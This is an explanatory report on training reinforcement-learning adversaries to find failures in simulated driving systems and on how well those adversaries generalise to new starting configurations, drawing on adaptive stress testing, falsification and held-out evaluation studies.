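# Do learned adversaries for testing self-driving cars still find failures when the traffic starts in new positions?

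## Testing a driving system with a learned adversary

Adaptive cruise control automatically speeds up and brakes a car so that it follows the one in front. Engineers can test it in a driving simulator by training a second program, over many simulated drives, to vary the front car's speed so that the follower runs into it. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) did this with two cars in a single motorway lane. In one of the starting arrangements that led to a crash, the cars were 15 m apart, both moving at a speed of 12 (presumably metres per second).

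Once training is over and the lead car's program no longer changes, the tester can check whether it still causes a crash when the cars start 12 m or 20 m apart, or when there is a third car. If it does, the tester can reuse the program and try each new arrangement with a single simulation. Otherwise, the tester has found one crash from one arrangement and must train again for the next. Qin and colleagues found further failures with the lead car both nearer and farther than 15 m, though some of their other failing arrangements had no failing arrangements near them.

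The *system under test* is the driving software being tested, which papers also call the ego, the victim or the target. The *adversary* is a vehicle or pedestrian whose behaviour a program learns in order to make the system under test fail. Some papers call it the "ado". A *starting configuration*, or start, is the set of positions, speeds and road users at the moment a simulation begins. A *held-out start* is one that the tester keeps out of training and uses only afterwards, with a *frozen* adversary, which has stopped learning. The adversary has to generalise to new starts, while the driving system stays the same. Here, "adversarially trained driving policy" means the adversary, though the phrase can also mean a driving system hardened against attacks, as in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

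### The simulation loop

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes a general setup in which a system acts in an environment and an adversary disturbs that environment. The survey calls the system a black box because neither the tester nor the adversary needs to know how it works inside.

At each time step of the cruise-control test, the adversary observes the distance between the cars, the follower's speed and its own speed, then picks one of three accelerations. The cruise control sets the follower's throttle from the same distance and speeds, and the simulator moves both cars forward by one step. At the end of the run, the adversary receives a score, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to raise that score on later runs.

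Qin and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, which could not directly start a car at a chosen speed. The later version of the work, *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023), describes a workaround in which both cars accelerate to their target speeds and the program then teleports them to the required distance.

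The adversary's three-number observation is enough to answer part of the opening question. A distance of 20 m is just another value of one of its inputs. None of the three numbers describes a third car, so this adversary could share a road with one but could not respond to it directly.

An adversary must also follow rules. If the lead car could reverse down the motorway, no cruise control could be safe, so a crash would not reveal a fault in the one being tested. Qin and colleagues therefore required the lead car's speed to stay between 0.1 and the speed limit. In this report, a *counterexample* is a run in which the system under test breaks its safety requirement while the adversary follows its rules.

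### The driving systems under test

The systems in these experiments are mostly simple controllers, and their details affect what a crash is worth as evidence. The cruise control of Qin and colleagues computes

$$u = K_p\,(d - d_{\text{safe}}) + K_d\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v_{\text{follower}})$$

and uses the result as its throttle command, cut off at a maximum and a minimum. Here $d$ is the distance from front bumper to front bumper, $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is 4.7 m, which is a car length of 4.54 m plus a small margin. This is a very trusting driver. At 15 m and equal speeds the first term is positive, so the follower speeds up, and it goes on closing in until only centimetres of clear road are left. A lead car that learns to crash such a follower has shown that the training method works. It has shown rather little about the cruise control in a production car.

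The *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM) is a more careful car-following rule that traffic researchers use to simulate ordinary drivers. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give its acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}},$$

where $s$ is the clear gap to the car ahead, $v_0$ the desired speed, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the car is closing in, $T$ the time gap the driver likes to keep, $s_0$ the gap at a standstill, and $a$ and $b$ the maximum acceleration and the comfortable braking rate. With the values that Kesting and colleagues list for a normal driver ($T$ = 1.5 s, $s_0$ = 2 m), a car behind a leader of equal speed at 12 m/s wants a gap of about 20 m. Their aggressive driver wants 13 m. The start in the cruise-control example leaves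 about 10.5 m of clear road, so if its speeds are in metres per second, the follower begins closer than even the aggressive driver would choose.

IDM handles only one lane. Its companion model, MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), covers lane changes. A car changes lanes only if the car behind in the new lane would not have to brake harder than a safe limit, around 4 m/s², and the change would bring a gain in acceleration. *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) sets out the second condition with a politeness factor, which determines how much the neighbours' gains and losses count against the driver's own.

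Kesting and colleagues describe IDM's braking strategy as collision-free. They add that traffic models of this kind assume rational drivers who avoid collisions, so crashes in simulation have no explanatory power. This makes such a model an awkward choice for the system under test. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, changed IDM to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car ahead and ignore anyone still on the kerb. Their adversary, a pedestrian, learned to come off the kerb quickly. They stated openly that the modified model is not safe and that they aimed to show that the search finds the model's faults.

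### Requirements and the robustness value

Searching for a counterexample to a stated requirement is called *falsification*. The requirement has to be exact enough for a computer to check, and researchers usually write it in a *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. The most common one for driving is signal temporal logic. Its basic statements are inequalities such as $d \ge 4.7$, and it joins them with "and", "not", "always", "eventually" and "until". The cruise-control requirement is that the distance always stays at or above the safe distance:

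$$\psi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(d \ge d_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ stands for "always" and $[0,T]$ is the length of the run.

A yes-or-no verdict on this formula gives a search little guidance, because nearly every early run passes and the verdict doesn't distinguish one pass from another. The *robustness value* instead measures how far a run is from the line between satisfying the requirement and breaking it, with a sign that shows which side the run is on. The term is unrelated to robustness in the everyday sense. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) lists the rules for computing it: the value of an inequality is its margin, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "not" flips the sign.

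Here are two invented runs of five readings each, both from the 15 m start:

| Reading | Run A: distance (m) | Run A: margin over 4.7 m | Run B: distance (m) | Run B: margin over 4.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 10.3 | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 4.3 | −0.4 |

Run A has a robustness value of 1.5, taken at its worst moment. Run B has a value of −0.4, so it breaks the requirement, and the cars have touched because 4.3 m is less than a car length. A reading of 4.6 m would also have broken the requirement, but with the bumpers still 6 cm apart, so a failure in this sense is not always a collision.

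A search can use the number to rank run A as closer to failure than a run that never dropped below 10 m. But Corso and colleagues note that the number can be non-smooth, which makes it hard to optimise, and that when a requirement mixes several quantities, the one with the largest values can dominate. Because "always" keeps only the worst moment, a brief dip to a given distance scores the same as a long stretch of tailgating at that distance.

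The sign that marks a failure differs between papers. Qin and colleagues write the requirement for the driving system as a formula, so a negative value means that the system failed. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, write the formula for the attacker's goal, so a positive value means that the attack succeeded.

### How the adversary learns

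Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning from rewards by trial and error. It produces a *policy*, a rule stored as a table or a neural network that maps what the adversary observes to its next action. The *reward* is a number that the adversary receives as it acts. In the work of Qin and colleagues, it is zero at every step except the last, when it equals the robustness value of the *negated* requirement, so run B receives +0.4 and run A receives −1.5. If the adversary breaks one of its own rules, the run receives a penalty instead, which is larger for higher-priority rules. The tester does not have to design the reward by hand, because it follows from the formulas.

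Koren and colleagues, by contrast, designed their reward by hand. Their pedestrian receives a small penalty at every step for moving unusually, and a large one at the end if it has caused no collision (10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance between it and the car). These penalties steer the search towards the failures that are most likely under a simple model of pedestrians, whereas the reward used by Qin and colleagues favours the worst violation that the rules permit.

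Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The *value function* gives the total discounted reward that an agent following policy $\pi$ can expect from a given state $x_t$:

$$V_\pi(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(x_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\right].$$

For the cruise-control adversary, the sum has only one nonzero term. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a run of 20 steps, the settings in the 2023 paper, a final reward of 0.4 gives the start a value of $0.99^{20} \times 0.4$, or about 0.33. In a run of 200 steps, the same violation would give a value of about 0.05. The value function matters for transfer because it assigns a value to every start, including those the adversary has never tried, and Qin and colleagues base their theorems on comparing these values.

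Three algorithms come up repeatedly. Q-learning estimates how good each action is in each state and mostly takes the action with the best estimate. It stores these estimates in a table or, in deep Q-learning, a neural network. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly and keeps each new version close to the last. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also rewards the policy for varying its actions, and it suits continuous controls. Chang and colleagues used it for an adversary with both throttle and steering.

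### A fixed sequence or a policy that reacts

Older falsification tools search for a single list of actions, fixed in advance, that ends in a violation, rather than for a policy. With three possible accelerations and 20 steps there are $3^{20}$ such lists, about 3.5 billion, and the number triples with each further step. Often the tool may choose the start as well. In the falsification contest reported by Ernst et al. (2021) in *ARCH-COMP 2021*, the task was to find both the initial conditions and the inputs over time that break a requirement. A tool with that freedom can choose a start that makes a violation easier to find, which a test on held-out starts doesn't allow.

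Qin and colleagues illustrate the weakness of a fixed list of moves with a small game in which a pursuer chases an evader on a grid. At each step, the evader moves one cell away from the pursuer, or stays put if a wall is in the way. From one start, the pursuer wins by going up three times and left twice, because the evader retreats into the top left corner and gets stuck. If the evader instead starts in that corner and the pursuer in the bottom right, the same five moves fail. On a ten-by-ten grid, the largest that Qin and colleagues tried, the trip from corner to corner takes 18 moves, far more than the five in the list. The list would almost certainly fail from the original start too if the evader could move two cells at a time.

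A policy chooses each move from what it observes, so it can keep producing moves for as long as the run lasts. Even a crude policy, such as "step towards the evader", produces five moves from the first start and many more from the second. Control engineers call the policy *closed-loop* and the fixed list, which doesn't use observations, *open-loop*. Corso and colleagues add that a policy can be easier to optimise when runs are long, because it doesn't have to represent the whole run explicitly. But they warn that reinforcement learning may need a great many simulations and that its training can be brittle. A fixed list is also simpler to keep if an engineer only wants to replay one known crash after each software update.

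Reinforcement learning does not always produce a policy that reacts to positions. Koren and colleagues compared two methods on the same crosswalk. The first, a neural network, took in the pedestrian's position and speed relative to the car. The second, Monte Carlo tree search, explores a branching tree of possible actions, and it identified each situation only by the history of choices since the start. If the pedestrian starts two metres further back, the same history describes a different situation.

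A network that does observe positions can still, in effect, memorise a run of moves. If it always trains from a single start in a simulator without randomness, its training covers only the states along the paths it takes. A policy that has memorised its moves can then earn the same reward as one that has learned to use the distance between the cars, and nothing in the training favours the second. The difference appears only when the cars start somewhere else, so the choice of training starts matters a great deal.

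## Training one adversary over a range of starting positions

The tester decides how each training run begins. The simplest choice is a single fixed start, such as two cars 15 m apart. The tester can also write a list of starts, or set a range for each variable and have the simulator draw a start for every run. This choice and what the adversary observes both affect what it can learn about new starts.

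### One start, a list or a fresh draw

Training on a fixed list of starting positions makes memorising harder but still possible. If the adversary can tell the listed positions apart, it can memorise a separate sequence of moves for each. If each starting position is instead drawn from a continuous range, the same one almost never comes up twice, so memorised moves help only if they also work from nearby positions.

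In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) studied how many training starts keep a network from memorising them in simple simulated tasks. They trained networks on between 1 and 100 random starts and tested them on 100 others. About ten training starts were enough for a two-link pendulum, and five for an arm that throws a ball into a box. When they used five boxes and specified which one to hit, the networks still overfitted with 100 training starts. A crosswalk with one car and one pedestrian has at least five quantities that can vary, so five or ten starts are unlikely to be enough.

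Zhang and colleagues also deliberately induced memorisation. They divided the states of a task into three groups and multiplied the reward in some groups by a random number that differed between starts. Networks trained from one start learned these meaningless rewards. With 100 training starts, networks could not learn them, and learned the real task as long as some of the real reward remained.

Training on freshly drawn starting positions also has a weakness, because it raises the average reward over the whole range. If one behavior, such as stepping out just in front of the car, causes a collision from most starts, the few starts that need a different behavior add little to that average. The adversary may therefore never learn to deal with them.

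### What the adversary observes

The first crosswalk network of Koren and colleagues received the pedestrian's position and speed relative to the car. If both start 50 m further along a uniform road, the network's inputs don't change, so it handles the new start without further training. The adversary in *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) instead receives the position and velocity of each car separately. It can subtract the positions to get the distance, but it has to learn from examples that only the difference matters.

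Camera images make generalising to new starting positions much harder. Zhang and colleagues found no overfitting when a network learned to balance a pole on a cart from four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed). The network clearly overfitted when it learned the same task from pixels. An adversary that learns from images could recognise a training start by a building in the background.

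Some adversaries, like the tree search on the crosswalk, receive only their own past actions as input and cannot observe the car or the road. Testers design them this way because a large simulator may not expose its internal state, and because the start and the actions so far determine everything that has happened if the simulator has no other randomness. If the tester adds the start to the input, such an adversary can learn a different sequence of actions for each start. It still cannot observe the car, so if an update made the car brake earlier, the pedestrian would move as before.

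### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a search for the *most likely* failure, which began in aviation and which Koren and colleagues brought to cars. It is still in use: *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. The adversary controls the disturbances $x_t$, meaning whatever is random in the surroundings, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or the noise in the car's sensors. It looks for the run that solves

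$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E,$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulator, $p$ comes from a model of ordinary behaviour, $T$ is the last step and $E$ is the set of failures.

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, but this formula multiplies probabilities, so we take logarithms to turn the product into a sum. The adversary receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. This makes the search a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The penalty has to be large enough that even a very unlikely failure scores better than an ordinary run without one.

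*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2019) gives two reasons to look for the most likely failure. It points to a fault that engineers can fix, and no other single failure can be more likely. The second reason holds only if the model of the other road users is accurate and the search doesn't get stuck at a less likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) points out that the method also tends to return unavoidable failures and to repeat the same type.

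For the crosswalk, the step penalty is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an action lies from the expected one in units of its usual variation. When the components of the action vary independently, it is

$$M(a) = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(a_i - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the expected value of component $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ its variance. Koren and colleagues expect a pedestrian to hold course, and set the variance of its acceleration to 0.01 sideways and 0.1 along its path. An acceleration of 0.3 then costs 3 points sideways but only 0.95 along the path.

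The distance is a rough substitute for the log-probability, which under this model falls with the square of $M$. The adversary receives the same total penalty for one violent step with $M = 10$ as for ten mild steps with $M = 1$, although the ten mild steps are about $e^{45}$ times as likely under the model. So the "most likely" failure in these experiments is the one with the smallest total distance, which may not be the most probable.

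The early versions ran a separate search from scratch for every start. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It searched from 100 starting arrangements of two aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of radar data, and found a near collision (less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of them. For the other 82, it is unknown whether the search failed or no near collision was possible, and the same uncertainty applies to every adversary's success rate.

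Koren and colleagues likewise trained a new network for each of three starting positions at a crosswalk. From 2 m back, the pedestrian walked into the road and turned towards the car, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian for the collision. From 4 m back, the pedestrian needed to do little more than keep walking, and they blamed the car for ignoring people on the kerb. Testers have good reason to want many starting positions, since moving the pedestrian 2 m changed both the collision and what engineers could learn from it.

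### One network for the whole crosswalk

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, ran the first clear test of a single adversary over a continuous range of starts. They kept the crosswalk, the pedestrian model and the modified IDM car, and let five variables differ from run to run:

| Starting variable | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
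| Pedestrian's position along the road | −1 m | 1 m |
| Pedestrian's position along the crosswalk | −6 m | −2 m |
| Car's position | −43.75 m | −26.25 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Car's speed | 8.34 m/s | 13.96 m/s |

The range is wide enough that, if the car never braked, it would reach the crosswalk in about 1.9 seconds from the nearest and fastest start and about 5.2 seconds from the farthest and slowest.

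Every training run began from a fresh uniform draw. The adversary was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step it received its own previous action and the five starting values, and its output set the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements. Koren and Kochenderfer expected it to generalise because small changes in position should call for similar behaviour. (Qin and colleagues later tried to turn this intuition into a bound, using the value function.)

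The alternative was to divide the range into a grid and train one adversary per cell. Two bins for each of the five variables require $2^5 = 32$ adversaries, and the grid then uses only two car positions, 30.6 m and 39.4 m, to represent the whole range from 26 m to 44 m. Three bins per variable require $3^5 = 243$ adversaries, and ten would require 100,000. Koren and Kochenderfer say that even the three-bin grid is hardly safer than the two-bin grid.

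They trained three kinds of adversary at the centre of each of the 32 cells: a tree search, a network that saw relative positions and speeds, and a recurrent network that saw only its previous action. They then ran the general network from the same 32 points. In a separate evaluation, they sampled starts from each cell and kept the general network's best result.

| Adversary | Collisions, out of 32 | Average reward | Best reward |
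|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, one per start | 21 | −192.92 | −145.80 |
| Network that sees positions, one per start | 29 | −229.80 | −139.38 |
| Recurrent network, one per start | 30 | −236.25 | −125.51 |
| General network, at the centre points | 25 | −148.48 | −98.85 |
| General network, best of each cell | 32 | −133.86 | −91.67 |

A reward nearer zero means that the pedestrian and the sensors behaved more normally before the collision. For scale, an adversary that picked its six action values at random from the model would receive about −2.35 per step, or −118 over a full 50-step run.

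The general network found 25 collisions at the 32 centre points (78%), against 30 (94%) for the recurrent networks trained one start at a time. Each single-start network was tested on the start it had trained on, while the general network had almost certainly not trained on any of the 32. The difference therefore reflects both the effect of sharing one network among all starts and the effect of testing it on new ones. To separate the two, Koren and Kochenderfer would have needed to run the single-start networks from each other's starts, a test they do not report. That test would also have shown how much training on random starts helps.

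The general network's failures were more likely, but by less than the averages suggest. A run without a collision loses at least 100,000 points, so the averages can only include starts where the adversary succeeded. Missing the hardest starts, where a collision takes strange behaviour, therefore raises an adversary's average. It doesn't raise the best reward, and the general network's best reward was also higher, at −98.85 against −125.51.

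The 32 out of 32 comes from an easier test than the 25 out of 32, because the network needed only one collision among several sampled starts in each cell. If it succeeded from 78% of starts everywhere, it would have a 71% chance of a perfect score with three independent tries per cell, and a 98% chance with five. Success probably varies between cells, which would lower these figures. Still, a perfect score is roughly what several tries per cell should produce, and it doesn't show that the network causes a collision from every start. The result is useful to a tester who wants at least one failure from each cell.

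All of these starts also lay inside the training range, so the experiment tested interpolation. It did not test starts outside that range, such as a pedestrian 8 m back or a car at 20 m/s. Within the range, the general network needed much less training. It settled after about 100 rounds, while the single-start networks were still improving after 500.

### Curricula over starts

A wider range of starting positions usually includes some where failures are rare. Early in training, the adversary may never cause a failure from those positions, so it has nothing to learn from. In the crosswalk experiment, the penalty for a miss grew with the final distance between pedestrian and car, so the adversary could learn to get closer even before it had caused a failure.

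Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, also tested adversaries without the distance penalty. With the pedestrian starting at −4 m and the penalty in place, a recurrent network, a tree search and Go-Explore all found collisions. With the pedestrian at −6 m and no penalty, the network found none in 100 rounds. Go-Explore, which keeps a pool of situations it has already reached and restarts from the promising ones, still found collisions. When the time step was halved and the run had twice as many steps, tree search failed too, but Go-Explore still succeeded. Because the starting position and the penalty changed together, we can't tell which change made the network fail. The general network of 2019 had trained on starts as far back as −6 m, but with the distance penalty.

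A *curriculum* is an order of training that goes from easy cases to hard ones. The *backward algorithm*, from *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* by Salimans and Chen (2018), builds one out of a single recorded success. Applied to a recorded crash, it works like this:

1. The tester resets the simulator to a moment just before the crash and trains the adversary from there.
2. Once the adversary causes the crash often enough, the tester moves the starting moment a little further back.
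3. This repeats until the adversary succeeds from the original start.

At each stage the adversary only has to learn a few new moves, because it already knows the rest. Suppose exactly one sequence of 20 two-way choices leads to a reward. An adversary that chooses at random needs on the order of $2^{20}$ attempts, or about a million, to find it. If it works backwards from the reward instead, the number of steps grows with the square of the sequence's length, and $20^2$ is only 400.

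Salimans and Chen used a demonstration that scored 71,500 points in the video game Montezuma's Revenge to train a network that scored 74,500. The average fell to 10,000 when they made the game repeat the network's last action a quarter of the time, which kept pushing it slightly off its path. Changing only the beginning, by adding up to 30 random idle moves, did little harm.

The training starts all lie along one recorded run, which seriously limits transfer. The adversary practises from earlier and earlier moments of the same crash, but never with the pedestrian two metres to the left. *First return, then explore* (2020) eases this limitation by collecting several successful runs and picking one at random at the beginning of each episode. Salimans and Chen also describe a robotics method by Florensa et al. (2017), which uses random actions to move a set of starts around and keeps those of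 suitable difficulty. This is closer to what a tester needs because the set can spread in any direction.

### Failures from a cheaper simulator

The backward algorithm can also use a failure found in a crude simulator to find one in a detailed simulator. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first found a crosswalk collision in a crude simulator, then used that collision as the recorded run in a detailed one. They moved the starting moment back as soon as one round of training produced a failure. If five moves in a row produced no failure, they rejected the recorded crash as an artefact of the crude simulator.

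They tried four differences between the simulators and counted the steps needed to find a failure:

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Expensive steps, ordinary training | Expensive steps, backward algorithm | The same, with the cheap network loaded | Cheap steps beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
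| No filter on noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| No simulation of laser-based perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The backward algorithm needed between 4.7% and 44.1% of the steps that ordinary training took in the slow simulator. The saving depends on the other simulator being fast, because with rounded values or without the filter, the two simulators together took more steps than ordinary training took in the slow one. In DriveSim, a detailed Nvidia simulator, the method found a failure after 4,060 steps and 10 hours. At that speed, 45,000 steps would have taken more than four days.

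Loading the network from the low-fidelity simulator usually saved even more, but sometimes it found no failure where a fresh network did. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer suspect that the loaded network varied its actions too little to explore. They also warn that the search favours failures that exist in the low-fidelity simulator and may miss others. Both simulators used the same start in each of the four comparisons, so the results concern transfer between simulators rather than between starting positions. The savings would help with a wide range of starts only indirectly, by letting a tester search from more of them.

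### Searching for starts after training

A tester can also train the adversary on a narrow range and look for useful starts afterwards. Humeniuk and colleagues did this on a simulated two-lane motorway, testing two driving systems trained by reinforcement learning. During the adversary's training, both cars started at 25 m/s, 32 m to 80 m apart. Training used 3,000 of the 4,000 test runs in the budget.

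The remaining 1,000 runs used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, to search a wider range of starting conditions. The algorithm varied the cars' positions, lanes and headings, and their speeds between 20 and 29 m/s. In each run, the adversarial car replayed actions recorded from an earlier failure, while the driving system reacted as usual. Together, the two stages found 60% to 70% more valid failures than training alone with the same budget. A failure counted as valid if the adversarial car was at a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre.

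Humeniuk and colleagues also tried varying the starting positions while the adversary was still learning. Their two-stage method found 11.4% more failures than this approach against one driving system and about 78% more against the other. They attribute the advantage to stability, because each stage changes only one thing at a time.

The genetic algorithm looks for starts where the replay works, so these figures don't measure how often the replay would succeed from a start chosen in advance. The replay also uses a fixed list of moves. None of the comparisons ran the trained network itself from the wider set of starts, although the network could have reacted to them.

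Other recent work focuses on choosing the next start. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a model to predict the probability of failure from the initial state, and uses the predictions to decide which start to test next. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) gives more training time to scenarios in which success looks unlikely, but it does so to train the driving system rather than an adversary.

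The same rule could help an adversary by making it practise on starts it neglects when trained on average reward. But as with the 82 aircraft encounters, some starts may allow no failure, and an adversary that always practises where it does worst would spend more and more of its training on them. *From Attacks to Curricula* prevents the corresponding problem for the driving system by requiring every scenario to have at least one safe solution. An adversary would need evidence that a failure is possible, which is much harder to get before anyone has found one.

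## How generalisation is measured

Koren and Kochenderfer's general network succeeded from 25 of 32 new starts, but that figure is hard to interpret alone. The result would be unimpressive if a pedestrian who just kept walking would have hit the car from 24 of those starts, but very good if no collision was possible from the seven where the network failed. Its significance also depends on how far the new starts were from the training starts and whether a careful driver could have stopped in time.

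### A test on held-out starts

Much of a sound test happens before training begins.

1. The tester writes down the distribution of starts: which quantities vary, over what ranges, and how often each value comes up. On the crosswalk, this was a uniform draw of five quantities.
2. The tester sets the held-out starts aside before any training, and uses a separate group of starts for tuning. Someone who trains ten adversaries and keeps the one with the best held-out result has used the held-out starts to choose it, so the result will look better than it should.
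3. The tester trains several adversaries on the remaining starts, changing only the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices.
4. The tester freezes each adversary and runs it the same number of times from every training start and every held-out start. A recurrent network may use its memory during a run, but the tester clears it before the next one.
5. The tester counts the counterexamples and reports the success rate on the training starts and on the held-out starts at each distance from them, with the uncertainty.

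Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general form of such a test. They use the word *context* for anything that stays the same during a run but can differ between runs, such as the level of a video game. A starting configuration is a context too. The test is *zero-shot* because the policy gets no practice in the new contexts. For a policy $\pi$, the generalisation gap is

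$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}),$$

where $R(\pi, C)$ is the average total reward over the contexts in the set $C$. If each counterexample earns 1 and every other run earns 0, $R$ is the success rate.

Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between training and test results only alongside the test result itself. A policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, and easier test contexts can also produce one. For finding failures, an adversary that succeeds from 90% of training starts and 70% of held-out starts is better than one that succeeds from 40% of both, even though its gap is larger.

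To state how far a start lies from the training range, the tester needs a common scale, because metres and metres per second don't mix. A simple choice is to divide each quantity by the width of its training range. On the crosswalk, the pedestrian trained between 2 m and 6 m back, so a pedestrian 8 m back lies half a width outside the range. A car at 20 m/s lies slightly more than one width outside. This scale treats nearer and farther alike, although a car that starts nearer has much less time to brake, so the direction belongs in the results as well. (Mathematicians measure how evenly a set of points fills a space by its dispersion or discrepancy, and either can show whether the held-out starts have missed a corner of the range.)

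### Inside the range, outside it, and with more cars

If an adversary trained with the cars 10 m to 20 m apart, a start at 15.3 m tests interpolation and a start at 30 m tests extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues add a third case, *combinatorial interpolation*, in which familiar values appear in a new combination. For example, if near cars were slow and far cars were fast in every training start, a start with a near, fast car would be a new combination. This start seems to lie inside the training range if the tester checks each quantity separately.

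Interpolation can be a very weak test. When the simulator draws a new start for every training run, as it did for the crosswalk network, a held-out start from the same range is just another draw, and the gap should be close to zero. Kirk and colleagues say that such a test rules out memorising and shows little else. To learn more, the tester has to leave a hole in the training range, for example by never training with the cars between 14 m and 16 m apart, or test starts outside it.

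Kirk and colleagues treat the number of objects as an ordered quantity, so an increase from two cars to three is much like an increase from 20 m to 30 m. Unlike an extra 10 m, though, an extra car may block the adversary's path or give the system under test something else to react to, and the adversary may have no input for it. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added ordinary traffic to a left turn across oncoming cars, with one trained adversary attacking. The average collision rate was 89% with no extra vehicles and 91% with either 30 or 50. The added vehicles drove normally, so the result shows that the attack still worked in heavier traffic. Adding a second adversary, or a car that always sits between the adversary and its target, would be a different test, and its success rate would have to be measured separately.

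### What held-out tests have shown elsewhere

Testing on new contexts became common in reinforcement learning only fairly recently. When Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues wrote *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the most common benchmarks still encouraged researchers to train and test on the same levels. They built CoinRun, a game in which the player must get past obstacles to reach a coin. A program can generate any number of levels for it. They trained networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels with no further training. They repeated the experiment five times, with a new set of training levels each time.

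With 100 training levels, the networks succeeded in 99.45% of runs on those levels and 66.79% on new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the figures were 89.24% and 87.58%. The gap between the two rates shrank from about 33 points to less than 2, and about a third of that change came from the networks doing worse on their training levels. An adversary's gap can also shrink because it does worse in training, which is another reason to publish both rates.

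These results are old, come from networks that learned from images, and depended heavily on the network's design. After training on 4,000 levels, the original design succeeded on 78.35% of new levels and a deeper one on 95.87%. A tester can't use these figures to work out how many starting positions an adversary needs, but they show that a network can score almost perfectly on its training set and still fail on a third of new levels.

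*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) applied the same kind of test to driving, using a simulator that assembles road maps from pieces such as curves and roundabouts. The driving system, rather than an adversary, had to generalise. A system trained on one map did much worse on held-out maps, and the difference shrank as the number of training maps grew.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with real traffic, using 1,000 recorded cases for training and 100 others for testing. With more than 100 training cases, the systems did slightly better on the test cases than on the training cases, so the gap was negative. They suspect that this was because people had carefully selected the test cases, while the training cases were raw data that included noisy and invalid ones. A tester who hand-picks held-out starts because they look interesting could also make the gap misleadingly small or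 large.

Li and colleagues also compared success rates rather than rewards, because rewards differ greatly between long and short roads. An adversary's reward can mislead in a similar way, because discounting reduces the reward for later violations. An adversary could therefore earn less reward on distant starts while causing just as many failures.

Later work has kept the basic design. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses 20 training contexts, 20 test contexts from inside the training range and 20 from outside it. The researchers train with ten seeds and run each policy ten times in every context. They report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. This makes comparisons between algorithms stable, but someone who plans to rely on a single trained adversary also needs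 to know how bad the worst quarter was.

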